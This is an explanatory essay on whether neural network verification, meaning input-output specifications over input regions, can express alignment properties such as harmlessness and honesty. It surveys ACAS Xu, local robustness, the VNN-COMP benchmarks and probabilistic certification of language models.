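# Whether input-output specifications over input regions can express honesty, harmlessness and other alignment properties

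## What is an input-output specification over an input region?

Neural network verification is the field of proving statements about how a trained neural network behaves. Testing checks a network only on the inputs someone tries, while a proof covers every input in a set, even an infinite one, so it can rule out failures that no tester thought to look for. Researchers first developed the methods on small networks, starting with controllers for autonomous systems such as aircraft and then image classifiers. Now that language models answer questions and act on people's behalf, it would also be valuable to prove, for example, that a model never helps anyone build a weapon or never lies to its user. But verifiers, the programs that try to prove or refute a statement about a given network, mostly handle statements of one form, and it is far from obvious that these properties can be written in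 that form.

To a verifier, a network is a function. It takes a list of n numbers and returns a list of m numbers, in symbols f: ℝⁿ → ℝᵐ, and the same input always gives the same output. An image classifier takes the brightness of each pixel and returns one score per label. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, define the verification problem for such a function as deciding whether

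for all x: P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)).

Here P is the precondition, a condition on the input, and the inputs that meet it make up the input region. Q is the postcondition, a condition on the output. The whole formula is an input-output specification, which holds if every input in the region produces an output that meets the postcondition. A single counterexample, an input in the region whose output fails the postcondition, refutes the specification.

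In an example from *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021), c is a picture of a handwritten digit, 28 by 28 pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1. The precondition is that every pixel of the input x is within 0.1 of the same pixel in c, and the postcondition is that the network gives x the same label as c. The region holds infinitely many pictures, but if c is a 7, the specification doesn't cover a 7 in somebody else's handwriting, and a network that mislabels c could still satisfy it. Albarghouthi explains that verification uses such limited specifications because nobody has a mathematical definition of recognising a cat in a picture, and people turn to deep learning exactly where they lack such a definition. He counts himself among the researchers who think specification is harder than verification.

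### What verifiers accept in practice

The formula leaves P and Q open, but in practice they are much more restricted. The standard format is VNN-LIB, a small language for writing constraints. The user gives the verifier the constraints and a file containing the network. Version 1.0 assumes a single network with one input and one output, which *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives as a reason for a successor. The constraints are most commonly linear, meaning that they compare sums of variables, each multiplied by a constant. On the input side, they usually set a lower and an upper bound for each number, so the region is a box. For the digit above, the box has 784 dimensions, one per pixel. On the output side, if the label is 7, nine inequalities require the score for 7 to be higher than the score for each other digit. Constraints may also be combined with "and" and "or",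 which allows a region made of several boxes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes this convention for the annual contest in which verifiers compete on the same problems.

A VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample to the specification. The verifier searches for values that satisfy every constraint in the file, and if none exist, the specification holds. Cordeiro and colleagues complain that the writer has to negate the specification by hand, and that a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics can take a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

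Asking only whether satisfying numbers exist also makes some statements impossible to express. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey, 2024) presents a compiler from a much richer language into VNN-LIB. Even that language cannot alternate "for all" with "there exists", because neither the format nor the solvers support it, so it cannot express a statement such as "For every question there is some wording that gets a correct answer".

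Users can work around some other limits of the grammar by moving part of the specification into the network. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark on electrical power grids whose constraints involve sines and cosines. These could not be written in VNN-LIB, so the proposers built the calculation into the network as an extra component and left only a simple bound for the postcondition. Another benchmark needed to compare the output with the input, so its proposers added a connection that copies the input through to the output. This second method may be useful for language, where whether an answer is harmful or false depends on the question. With either change, the verifier examines a different network from the one in use.

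*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced a version that accepts several networks at once, networks with several inputs and outputs, and constraints on the intermediate values in a network's hidden layers. It also allows two copies of one network in the same query, so a specification can relate one run to another. Tools and benchmarks have not fully adopted the new version. Of the 30 benchmarks in the 2026 competition, 26 still came with a version 1.0 specification and only four required 2.0, so specifications still usually cover a single run of one network.

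### A proof by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and one output, y. Its two internal units are of a very common kind, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The precondition is that x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1, and the postcondition is y ≥ 0. In the style of VNN-LIB 1.0, which numbers variables from zero, the query is:

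```
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X0) (<= X0 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= 0.0 X1) (<= X1 1.0)))
(assert (< Y0 0.0))
```

The last line is the negated postcondition, and it needs a strict inequality. With "less than or equal", the input (0, 0) would satisfy the query because y is exactly 0 there, and the verifier would report a true specification as false.

Interval arithmetic is the cheapest way to attempt the proof. It carries a lower and an upper bound through the network one operation at a time:

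- x₁ + x₂ lies in [0, 2], so the first ReLU also lies in [0, 2].
- x₁ − x₂ lies in [−1, 1], so the second ReLU lies in [0, 1].
- The difference of the two therefore lies in [0 − 1, 2 − 0], which is [−1, 2].

This gives y ≥ −1, which is true but useless. No input produces −1, because that would require both a sum of 0, which occurs only at (0, 0), and a difference of 1, which occurs only at (1, 0). Albarghouthi attributes this kind of looseness to intervals bounding each quantity separately, without tracking how two quantities depend on the same input.

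Splitting the square along its diagonal fixes the proof. Where x₁ ≤ x₂, the difference x₁ − x₂ is at most 0, so the second ReLU returns 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which cannot be negative. Where x₁ ≥ x₂, both ReLUs return their inputs unchanged, so y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which also cannot be negative. The two halves cover the whole square, so the specification holds. The proof needs algebra as well as the split, because in the second half intervals alone would still give a lower bound of −1, and only cancelling x₁ removes the problem. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, does much the same on a large scale. It passes linear bounds through the network and, when the bounds are too loose, splits the problem into cases.

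A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false specification, and complete if it certifies every true one, given enough time. Interval arithmetic is sound because its intervals always contain every value that the network can produce, but it isn't complete, since it failed to prove something true. The method with the split is also complete, at least for networks made of ReLUs and linear steps, because there are finitely many cases and each is a linear problem. The developers of the verifier PyRAT claim both properties for it on ReLU networks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025).

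Many tools give up soundness or completeness. Among the entrants that Ladner and colleagues list, SuperSimple computes bounds without splitting cases and returns "unknown" when they are too loose, so it is incomplete by design. SobolBox samples inputs, searches around the promising ones for a violation and, if the output range it has found contains none, reports that the specification holds. Its developer calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound", because such a search can miss violations. If the little network's postcondition is changed to y ≤ 1.99, the specification is false, since (1, 1) gives y = 2. But the violations fill less than one part in 25,000 of the square, and a thousand inputs drawn uniformly at random would miss all of them about 96 times in 100. SobolBox searches more cleverly than that, but its failure to find a counterexample still doesn't prove that none exists.

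Rounding can weaken a soundness guarantee. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers run networks in rounded arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that for inputs very close to the boundary of a property, the verdict can depend on numerical details of how the network runs.

### Language models and what people want from them

A language model is also a neural network, but it works on text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. The network takes a sequence of tokens and returns, for each token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To produce a reply, a program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end. A paragraph therefore takes hundreds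 of runs, with a random choice after each. An agent is a language model connected to software that can act on its output. When the model produces text in the form of a tool call, such as a web search, an edit to a file or a payment, the software carries out the operation, adds the result to the sequence and runs the model again.

People who want such systems to be safe usually ask for properties with everyday names. A model is harmless if it does not injure people or help others injure them. It is sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or useful. It is honest if it asserts only what it believes and does not try to create false impressions. It pursues a goal if it chooses its actions because they tend to bring about some outcome, and changes them when circumstances change. These definitions refer to injury, belief and purpose, none of which is a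 number at a network's input or output.

That is not necessarily a problem, because a property may depend only on which outputs a system gives to which inputs, and not on how the system computes them. Such a property is called functional, and anyone with a complete record of the system's inputs and outputs could tell whether the system has it. Within the unit square, the small network above computes the same function as the formula x₂ + min(x₁, x₂), which contains no ReLU, so the two have the same functional properties there. Containing two ReLUs is not a functional property, because the network has it and the formula does not, so no condition on inputs and outputs can express it.

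Input-output specifications express functional properties by construction. Albarghouthi says that they specify what a network does but not how it arrives at the answer. Roy and colleagues see this as an advantage, since engineers can rebuild a network without rewriting its specification. Whether it is also an advantage for honesty depends on whether two systems could give the same output for every input while only one of them believed what it said.

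### Expressing, deciding, affording

People arguing about how to verify AI often confuse three questions: whether a property can be expressed, whether an algorithm can decide if it holds, and whether that check is practical to run.

A precondition and a postcondition express a property if they hold together exactly when the property does. Most of the difficulty is in making the match exact. For example, the specification "no reply contains a word from this list" is easy to write, and a computer can quickly check a given reply against it, but it doesn't express harmlessness, because a reply can be dangerous without using any of the listed words.

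A kind of specification is decidable if some procedure always ends with the right verdict. Specifications with linear conditions on the inputs and outputs are decidable for networks that consist of linear steps and ReLUs, because they translate into linear real arithmetic, which is decidable. Albarghouthi notes that no procedure can settle every formula once formulas may contain functions such as the cosine. This limit matters less for real systems, because a network on an actual computer handles rounded numbers and prompts of limited length, and so has finitely many possible inputs. A program could in principle go through them one at a time, provided that it can check the postcondition.

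In practice, checking a specification can take too much computation. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 tokens. Proof by cases avoids listing the inputs, but every ReLU whose sign the bounds don't determine can double the number of cases, so 60 of them may produce about 10¹⁸ cases. Good verifiers prune nearly all of these, but they can't be expected to always succeed, because deciding formulas of linear real arithmetic is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance. Kaulen, who proposed one of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe, ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers, with 10,000 specifications for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per check. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 ran out of time, even though the networks had been trained specifically to be certifiable. The share of timeouts was 6.58% for one network and 14.33% for a wider network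 on the same images with the same size of perturbation.

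## What has been specified and verified in this form so far?

### Collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that advises an unmanned aircraft to turn when another aircraft comes too close. It stored its advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware, so engineers explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that need less than three megabytes. Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network also accepts every input between the simulated ones. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) therefore set out to prove properties of the networks.

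Each network takes five numbers:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder)
- θ, the angle to the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own
- v_own, the aircraft's own speed
- v_int, the intruder's speed

Two further quantities, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advisory, determine which of the 45 networks runs. Each network outputs five scores, one for each possible advisory: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left or weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left or strong right (3 degrees per second). The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total and, according to Ladner and colleagues, about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

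One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked concerns a distant intruder that is much slower than the aircraft itself. A turn would be pointless there, so the property requires the score for clear of conflict to stay below a fixed threshold. It has the shape

for all x: (ρ ≥ a and v_own ≥ b and v_int ≤ c) ⇒ y_clear ≤ d,

where a, b, c and d are constants that turn "distant", "fast", "slow" and "low" into numbers. The property is weaker than it may sound, because another advisory could still score even lower than clear of conflict and win.

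Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, to handle ReLUs. It proved the property for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours and 1.5 million case splits, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of ReLU states in a single network. Reluplex also proved two properties that forbid a clear-of-conflict advisory when the intruder is straight ahead, each for 42 networks.

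Another property required that the "clear of conflict" advisory never receive the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks for which it reported a result. Katz and colleagues explain that this behaviour later turned out to be acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The verifier's results were correct, but the specification was wrong, even though it concerned five inputs with plain physical meanings.

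Each of these properties covers a single run of a single network, and none refers to collisions. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft respond.

### Local robustness

For a network that looks at photographs, nobody can write rules like these, because "a pedestrian is ahead" doesn't translate into inequalities about pixels. Researchers mostly verify a different property, local robustness. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, define it as

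for all x′: ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x) = f(x′).

Here x is one particular input, f returns a label, and ε is the maximum distance between x and x′. This distance is usually measured as the largest change in any single pixel, so the region is a box. The handwritten digit in the previous section was an example, with ε = 0.1.

Local robustness is popular because it doesn't require defining a category such as "cat". A person labels one picture, and the specification extends that label to pictures so similar that nobody would label them differently. Alberti and colleagues note that it can be applied to text as well as images.

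A certificate for one image covers every picture in its box, including any that an attacker might construct. It shows that the label is right only if the specification names the correct one. It doesn't cover other pictures of the same object, or even the same photograph moved sideways by a few pixels, since the shift can change individual pixels by far more than ε.

Many images in a test set also receive no certificate. In Kaulen's benchmark, described in the previous section, one network correctly classified 83.54% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Its certified accuracy, the share of images with both a correct label and a proof of robustness, was 66.04% when each colour value could change by up to 2/255. For a network trained for changes of up to 8/255, accuracy was 57.19% and certified accuracy was 35.49%. Even these larger changes are small compared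 with the differences between photographs that a person would give the same label.

### Specifications that say more

Robustness treats all mistakes alike. A self-driving car can afford to mistake a dog for a cat but not a tree for another car, as Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks*, observe. They assigned a distance d(i, j) to each pair of labels, for example using a hierarchy in which hamsters and mice are both small mammals. If the true label is i, and the network gives label j the probability P(j|x), the specification limits the average distance:

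Σⱼ d(i, j) P(j|x) ≤ ε, for all x in the region.

Suppose the picture shows a hamster, "mouse" is at distance 1, "lorry" is at distance 10, and ε is 1. A network that gives hamster 45%, mouse 50% and lorry 5% has an average distance of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so it meets the specification even though its top label is wrong. If it instead gives them 80%, 5% and 15%, its top label is right, but the average distance is 0.05 + 1.5 = 1.55, so it fails the specification. This specification is therefore neither stricter nor looser than robustness.

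It is also harder to verify. A classifier computes its probabilities from raw scores yⱼ by taking the exponential of each and dividing by their sum. Multiplying the inequality by that sum, which is always positive, gives

Σⱼ exp(yⱼ) (d(i, j) − ε) ≤ 0.

This removes the division but leaves the exponentials. Given lower and upper bounds on a score, the verifier can draw a straight line between the two ends of the exponential curve. The curve lies below that line, so the verifier lets the exponential take any value between the curve and the line. This turns the check into a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve efficiently. If nothing in the enlarged set violates the inequality, the specification holds. A violating point may be one that the network can't produce, so the method is sound but incomplete.

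Qin and colleagues used the same approach for a network that predicts how a damped pendulum moves. The pendulum's energy is

E = mgh + ½ml²ω²,

where m is its mass, g the gravitational acceleration, h its height, l its length and ω its angular velocity. Friction can only remove energy, so the predicted next state must not have more energy than the current one. Unlike the postconditions above, this one compares the output with the input, and it contains squares of both.

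Their remaining example is an accounting system that reads handwritten digits and adds them up, where the specification bounds the expected error in the total. This error depends on many runs of the network, but someone still has to know the correct amounts. The new methods let a verifier use such knowledge but don't produce it, so the energy formula has to come from physics, and people have to decide how far apart two labels are.

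### What the 2026 competition checks

The annual competition had 30 benchmarks in 2026, up from the 25 that Kaulen and colleagues report for 2025. The 2026 benchmarks contain 3,618 checks on 553 networks. These networks range from about a hundred parameters to 138 million, while large language models have billions. Only 18 checks use the largest network, and some of those allow just one pixel to change.

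The table shows some of the variety.

| Benchmark | What the network does | Input region | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | labels photographs | a small box around one photograph | the original label keeps the highest score |
| Collins RUL | estimates the remaining life of an aircraft component | ranges of sensor readings | the estimate lies in an expected range |
| NN4Sys | includes a learned database index | an interval of inputs | the prediction error stays within a bound |
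| ML4ACOPF | predicts settings for a power grid | small changes to a known pattern of demand | breaches of the grid's limits stay within a tolerance |
| Cersyve | certifies that a controlled system stays safe | the entire bounded range of states | two inequalities that define a valid certificate |
| SafeNLP | sorts sentences into two classes | a box around versions of one sentence, as vectors | every point falls in the positive class |

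Most checks are still for robustness. Going by the proposers' descriptions, 2,227 of the 3,373 checks in the main track (66%) test whether a label stays the same or an object is still detected when the input changes. Another 332 belong to benchmarks that mix robustness with other properties or have no description yet, so the share could be as high as about three quarters.

Nearly half of the 2,227 come from SafeNLP, the one benchmark that clearly concerns language. It uses two sets of sentences, one about users asking a chatbot whether it is human and the other about medical queries. For each positive sentence, the proposers generated versions with the same meaning by altering characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. Another model, Sentence-BERT, turned these versions into vectors, and the smallest box containing the vectors became the input region. The box has 30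 dimensions. The verifier examines a network with one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and about 4,000 parameters, which the proposers suggest using as a filter in front of a larger system. A proof would show that the filter recognises every point in the box, but it wouldn't constrain what the chatbot replies.

Verifiers handle most of these checks. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck, which two researchers wrote in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108. These figures overstate how well the tools would do on systems in use, because several proposers simplified their networks to suit the tools. The NN4Sys team replaced a tree of small networks with a single larger one because verifiers handle switching between networks poorly or not at all. The transformers in another benchmark share their basic architecture with language models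 but have only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters.

### The neglected part

Seshia, Desai and colleagues argued in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that researchers were working hard on verifying neural networks but writing surprisingly little about what to verify. A proof that a network meets a specification is only as useful as the specification, and they thought it would be very hard, if not impossible, to write a formal one for a network that imitates human perception.

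They found it much easier to specify the system around the network. In their example, a car brakes automatically when a network detects an obstacle in the camera image. Nobody can define "obstacle" in pixels, but engineers can require that, whenever the car is moving, its distance from every object exceeds some minimum. This requirement doesn't yield a specification for the network. Seshia and colleagues had derived constraints on the network's inputs from such requirements, but describe them as guidance on where to search for counterexamples.

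They also doubted that robustness was enough, since some misclassifications matter much more than others. They suggested describing inputs by their content, such as the positions of cars and pedestrians, and treating the image as rendered from that description. Two inputs would then be close if their scenes were similar, even if many pixels differed.

Seven years later, Alberti and colleagues still considered the field centred on robustness. They partly blame the VNN-LIB format, which Cordeiro and colleagues also criticised, because its designers had local robustness in mind. Alberti and colleagues built CAISAR, a platform that lets users write specifications in a richer language and translates them for nine existing verifiers. One example requires two networks' outputs to be within 0.125 of each other for every input in a box.

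Alberti and colleagues also warn of an "embedding gap" between the specification a user has in mind and the one a verifier checks. Software often rescales an image before passing it to the network. If it divides each pixel value by 0.25, a change of 0.1 in the image becomes 0.4 at the network's input. A proof that covers changes of 0.1 at that input covers changes of only 0.025 in the image. The proof is correct, but someone who reads ε as a change to the image will overestimate what it covers.

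The competition supports much of this criticism. It still uses the ten ACAS Xu properties from 2017. Successful proofs of the distant-intruder property then took 2.7 hours on average, and the organisers now allow 116 seconds per check. The four benchmarks that need the more expressive version 2.0 account for only 200 of the 3,618 checks. Much research also still aims to speed up familiar checks. For example, *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cut average verification time by 17% to 30% on 500 problems drawn from handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

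### Why these properties could be written down

The ACAS Xu properties could be written because each input measures something physical. An engineer can describe distant intruders with an inequality on the distance ρ, and anyone can check whether a real encounter falls in that region. A pixel measures brightness, but no simple condition on brightness picks out the photographs that contain a pedestrian. Local robustness avoids this problem by starting from a photograph that someone has already labelled.

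Some benchmarks instead use a generator, a network that draws images, much as Seshia and colleagues proposed to render images from scenes. In LinearizeNN, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The input region bounds the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings, and a generator draws what the camera would see. The specification can then refer to positions and angles again, but a proof covers only images that the generator can draw, which may not include all the images a real camera produces.

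The regions are also bounded. Speeds, angles and pixel values all have limits, so a verifier that propagates bounds through a network has finite numbers to start from. A bounded region can still be large. Cersyve, for example, covers every state that its controllers may encounter within fixed limits. But a large region can make verification take too long. Reluplex timed out on a property that forbade strong turns whenever vertical separation was large, which Katz and colleagues attributed to the large input region and the particular network.

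Finally, a verifier can check each postcondition directly on the output. The ACAS Xu advisory is the one with the lowest of five scores, and the remaining life of a component is a single number. This is harder when the output is a picture. In the cGAN benchmark, a generator has to draw a vehicle at a requested distance. No formula measures distance in a picture, so the benchmark adds a second network to estimate it, and the specification requires the estimate to be close to the requested distance. If the estimate is wrong, the specification can hold even though the vehicle is at the wrong distance.

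SafeNLP gets a bounded input region and a readable postcondition by representing sentences as vectors and reducing replies to a choice between two classes. Its 30 input numbers have no individual meanings like distance or speed, so an engineer can't describe a kind of request by setting limits on them. Specifying the regions therefore required starting from example sentences and building a box around each.

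## How can a region of prompts be described?

Suppose someone wants to prove that a language model refuses all requests for help with a crime. The precondition would have to separate those requests from every other prompt. Ranges of numbers were enough for the collision-avoidance networks. A prompt also reaches a network as numbers, but no set of ranges picks out the criminal requests.

### Why a box does not work

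Each token in the vocabulary has an arbitrary identifying number, so tokens 5,000 to 5,100 are an unrelated collection of words. The model replaces each token with its embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned in training. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings, so a box in embedding space looks more promising than a range of token numbers.

But prompts that are close in this space can be requests for different things. "How do I help a burglar?" and "How do I stop a burglar?" differ in one word. "How do I pick a lock?" and "I've no key to this house, so what's the quickest way in?" may be requests for the same help, yet they share few words and have different lengths. A 20-token prompt becomes 20 embeddings, so a box around it contains only sequences of 20 embeddings. Even if shorter prompts were padded to the same length, a box containing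 both the lock question and the house question would also contain a vast number of innocent questions.

Most points in any box also correspond to no text. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens supplies only 100,000 points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. If a verifier proves a specification for the whole box, the proof covers the real prompts inside. But a counterexample may be a point that nobody could type, so the specification can fail even when the property people care about holds.

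The SafeNLP benchmark represents a whole sentence as one vector, which removes the problem of length, but it is then difficult to choose the size of the region. *NLP Verification* (2024) measures how many newly generated rewordings of a sentence fall inside a verified region. It reports that when a region contains everything within a fixed distance of a sentence, a larger region contains more rewordings but is harder to verify. Regions built around actual rewordings did better, partly because their size suited the embedding space and partly because their shape fitted the sentences more closely. However, a language model takes tokens as input, not sentence vectors, so these regions only suit filters like SafeNLP's.

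### Synonyms

A smaller region contains one prompt and the versions of it that replace words with synonyms. For text classifiers, *SAFER* (2020) defines this region by a fixed table of synonyms and a limit R on how many words may change. If a sentence has 20 words with eight synonyms each, and R is 3, the region contains 596,001 sentences. If every word may change, it contains about 10¹⁹.

A verifier can avoid checking the versions one by one by enclosing the embeddings of the synonyms at each position in a simple shape. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) uses the smallest box that contains them and then applies interval arithmetic. Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, with "take" at (1, 1), "steal" at (1, 4) and "swipe" at (4, 1). The smallest box runs from 1 to 4 in both directions, so it also contains (4, 4), where there might be no word or an unrelated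 one such as "return". The convex hull of the three points, a triangle, has half the area and leaves out (4, 4), but it still contains (2, 2), which may not be a word either.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) build such a hull for each token and allow any combination of points, one from each hull. The resulting region describes an enormous number of sentences compactly, but every sentence has the original word order and number of positions. So it leaves out translations, requests spread over several messages and most ordinary paraphrases. In the paper's experiments, rewriting whole sentences usually changed the features that researchers read from a model's internals more than swapping one synonym did.

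The region can also include too much. A table that lists "choose" as a synonym of "pick" and "curl" as a synonym of "lock" turns "How do I pick a lock?" into "How do I choose a curl?" *S-GBT* (2026) instead uses each word's nearest neighbours in embedding space as its synonyms. This needs no table but can include opposites, since "legal" and "illegal" occur in similar contexts. A few odd sentences may not matter much for a film-review classifier, but in a precondition about crime they change which requests the model has to refuse.

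### Patterns of text

A precondition can also describe the text itself. The pattern

How do I (open | force | pick) (a | this | my neighbour's) (lock | door | safe)?

describes 27 questions, and allowing any number of repetitions of "please" at the end makes the set infinite. Computer scientists call the sets that such patterns describe regular languages. A computer can test whether a prompt belongs to one by reading it once from left to right, and the region contains no points that aren't text.

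Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that proving a claim about every prompt in a region is tractable only if the region has a symbolic description of this kind. They contrast this with a region that contains every string up to some length, where a sound verifier that can only query the model needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the number of strings. If the verifier certified a model after trying every prompt except one, it would also wrongly certify a model that gave the same answers to those prompts but a harmful answer to the one it skipped.

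The same argument applies to regions with short descriptions. A pattern for "any 20 lower-case letters" fits on one line but describes about 2 × 10²⁸ strings. A symbolic region only helps if the verifier can also reason about the model symbolically. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose approximating the model with a weighted automaton, a finite-state machine that reads a string one token at a time. It multiplies the weights along each path through its states and adds the results to get a number such as the string's probability. Established methods can then combine this automaton with one that describes the region.

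Building the automaton takes too much computation to be practical. The method fills a table with a row and a column for every string up to a chosen length. With 100,000 tokens and a maximum length of two, the table has about 10²⁰ entries. The construction also covers only one-layer transformers, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't implemented it on a real one.

Even with a more efficient method, someone would have to write the pattern. Every finite set of strings is a regular language, so if prompts have a maximum length, a pattern for all criminal requests exists in principle. But it might be little better than a list, and someone would have to decide which prompts belong on it. The patterns that people can write in practice cover the phrasings they thought of.

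### A region learned from examples

People can often recognise members of a category that they can't define, so another option is to train a network on their judgements. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, by Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020), applies this to a driving network from Audi that reads camera images and suggests where the car should go next. They wanted to prove that the network never suggests steering to the far left when the road bends to the right.

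People labeled images, and a small classifier learned to reproduce the labels from the values that the driving network computed in a layer near its output. The verifier then searched for values at this layer that made the classifier output "bends right" and the rest of the driving network output "far left". This made the precondition a constraint on the output of a known network, the classifier, and the verifier could ignore the driving network's many earlier layers.

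Cheng and colleagues allowed only values within the ranges seen at that layer on the training images, which came from one stretch of a German motorway, because allowing all values would have been too broad. The proof therefore needs a monitor in the car that warns when the values leave those ranges. Under these conditions, they proved the property about steering to the far left. They couldn't prove that the network never suggests going straight on when the road bends to the right, and suspected a fault in the network itself. For other preconditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the classifier did little better than chance, perhaps because a network that only suggests a route discards information about neighbouring traffic before its last layers.

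The proof also assumes that the classifier is right about every image. Cheng and colleagues let γ be the probability that an image has the property but the classifier misses it. They conclude that the guarantee then holds only with probability 1 − γ, provided that the training images the classifier missed are also safe.

This guarantee can look stronger than it is when the property is rare. If one prompt in 10,000 asks for help with a crime, a classifier that misses every such request has γ = 0.0001, so the formula gives 99.99% for a proof that covers no criminal requests. A good classifier would recognise many paraphrases that a synonym table leaves out, but the proof would cover only the requests the classifier recognised, and an attacker would look for the others.

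### A distribution over prompts

The remaining approach is to replace the region with a probability distribution D, a rule for drawing prompts at random, and measure how often the model fails. The result is a probabilistic specification, such as "for a prompt drawn from D, the response is safe with probability at least 0.99". *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides a programming language for writing these distributions. The programmer draws a graph whose nodes are things such as questions, drugs or obstacles on a road. The program picks nodes at random, turns them into a prompt and sends it to the model. It then passes the response to an oracle, a fixed check that labels it as satisfying or violating the property.

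One small example is a graph of seven questions about buying illegal drugs without getting caught, with links between questions of similar meaning. Each run starts at a random question, follows links to a second and then a third, and passes only if all three replies are safe. The links allow only 22 sequences of questions. A certificate for this program does not cover any other question, or the same seven reworded. Other graphs are much larger, such as a graph of medical knowledge with more than 100,000 nodes, which supplies questions about which drug treats one disease but is unsafe for patients with another.

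The program usually obtains its certificate with the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard method from 1934. The steps are:

1. Fix the distribution, the model with all its settings, and the oracle.
2. Draw n prompts independently from the distribution.
3. Run the model on each and count the violations, x.
4. Find the violation rates that are compatible with this count.

For the last step, let p be the unknown probability of a violation. The chance of seeing exactly k violations in n runs is C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k runs fail. To get an upper bound with 95% confidence, the method finds the rate p̄ at which x or fewer violations would have a probability of only 5%:

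Σₖ₌₀ˣ C(n, k) p̄ᵏ (1 − p̄)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05.

Any higher rate would make a result this good even less likely. With no violations, only the first term remains, so (1 − p̄)ⁿ = 0.05 and p̄ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 300 prompts without a violation, p̄ is 0.0099, or about 1%. The version in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) also gives a lower bound, so it splits the 5% between the two bounds, which raises the upper bound to about 1.2%.

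The 95% confidence level describes how reliable the method is. If the true violation rate were exactly 1%, a test of 300 prompts would still find no violations about 4.9% of the time. To show with the same confidence that violations happen less than once in a million prompts, a tester needs about three million prompts with no violations.

The calculation needs independent draws from a fixed distribution, so Chaudhary and colleagues start every run from the same state and require that the oracle keep no memory of earlier runs. The calculation doesn't depend on the model's size or design, so it also works for models that outsiders can only query.

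### What Lumos measured

Chaudhary and colleagues tested two models that answer questions about images, Llava-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on simulated driving scenes. As Seshia and colleagues had suggested, the program describes a scene's content and a simulator draws it, so the correct answer can be determined from the program's description. The table gives 95% intervals for the percentage of correct answers.

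| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | Llava | 89–96 | 50–62 |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78–88 | 3–10 |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Llava | 19–30 | 58–71 |
| Is it necessary to stop? | Qwen2-VL | 49–61 | 79–90 |
| Does a building block the route? | Llava | 58–73 | 48–63 |
| Does a building block the route? | Qwen2-VL | 76–88 | 81–91 |

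They report 200 samples for each interval, but exactly 200 yes-or-no results can't produce the 83.2% accuracy they give for Qwen2-VL's right turns in clear weather. In rain, its accuracy on the same question fell to 6%. They call this a critical safety risk, but in the failure they show, the model refuses to turn because of poor visibility, which they describe as excessive caution. Llava's results on stopping are more worrying. In one scene with a barrier directly ahead, it answered that the road was clear.

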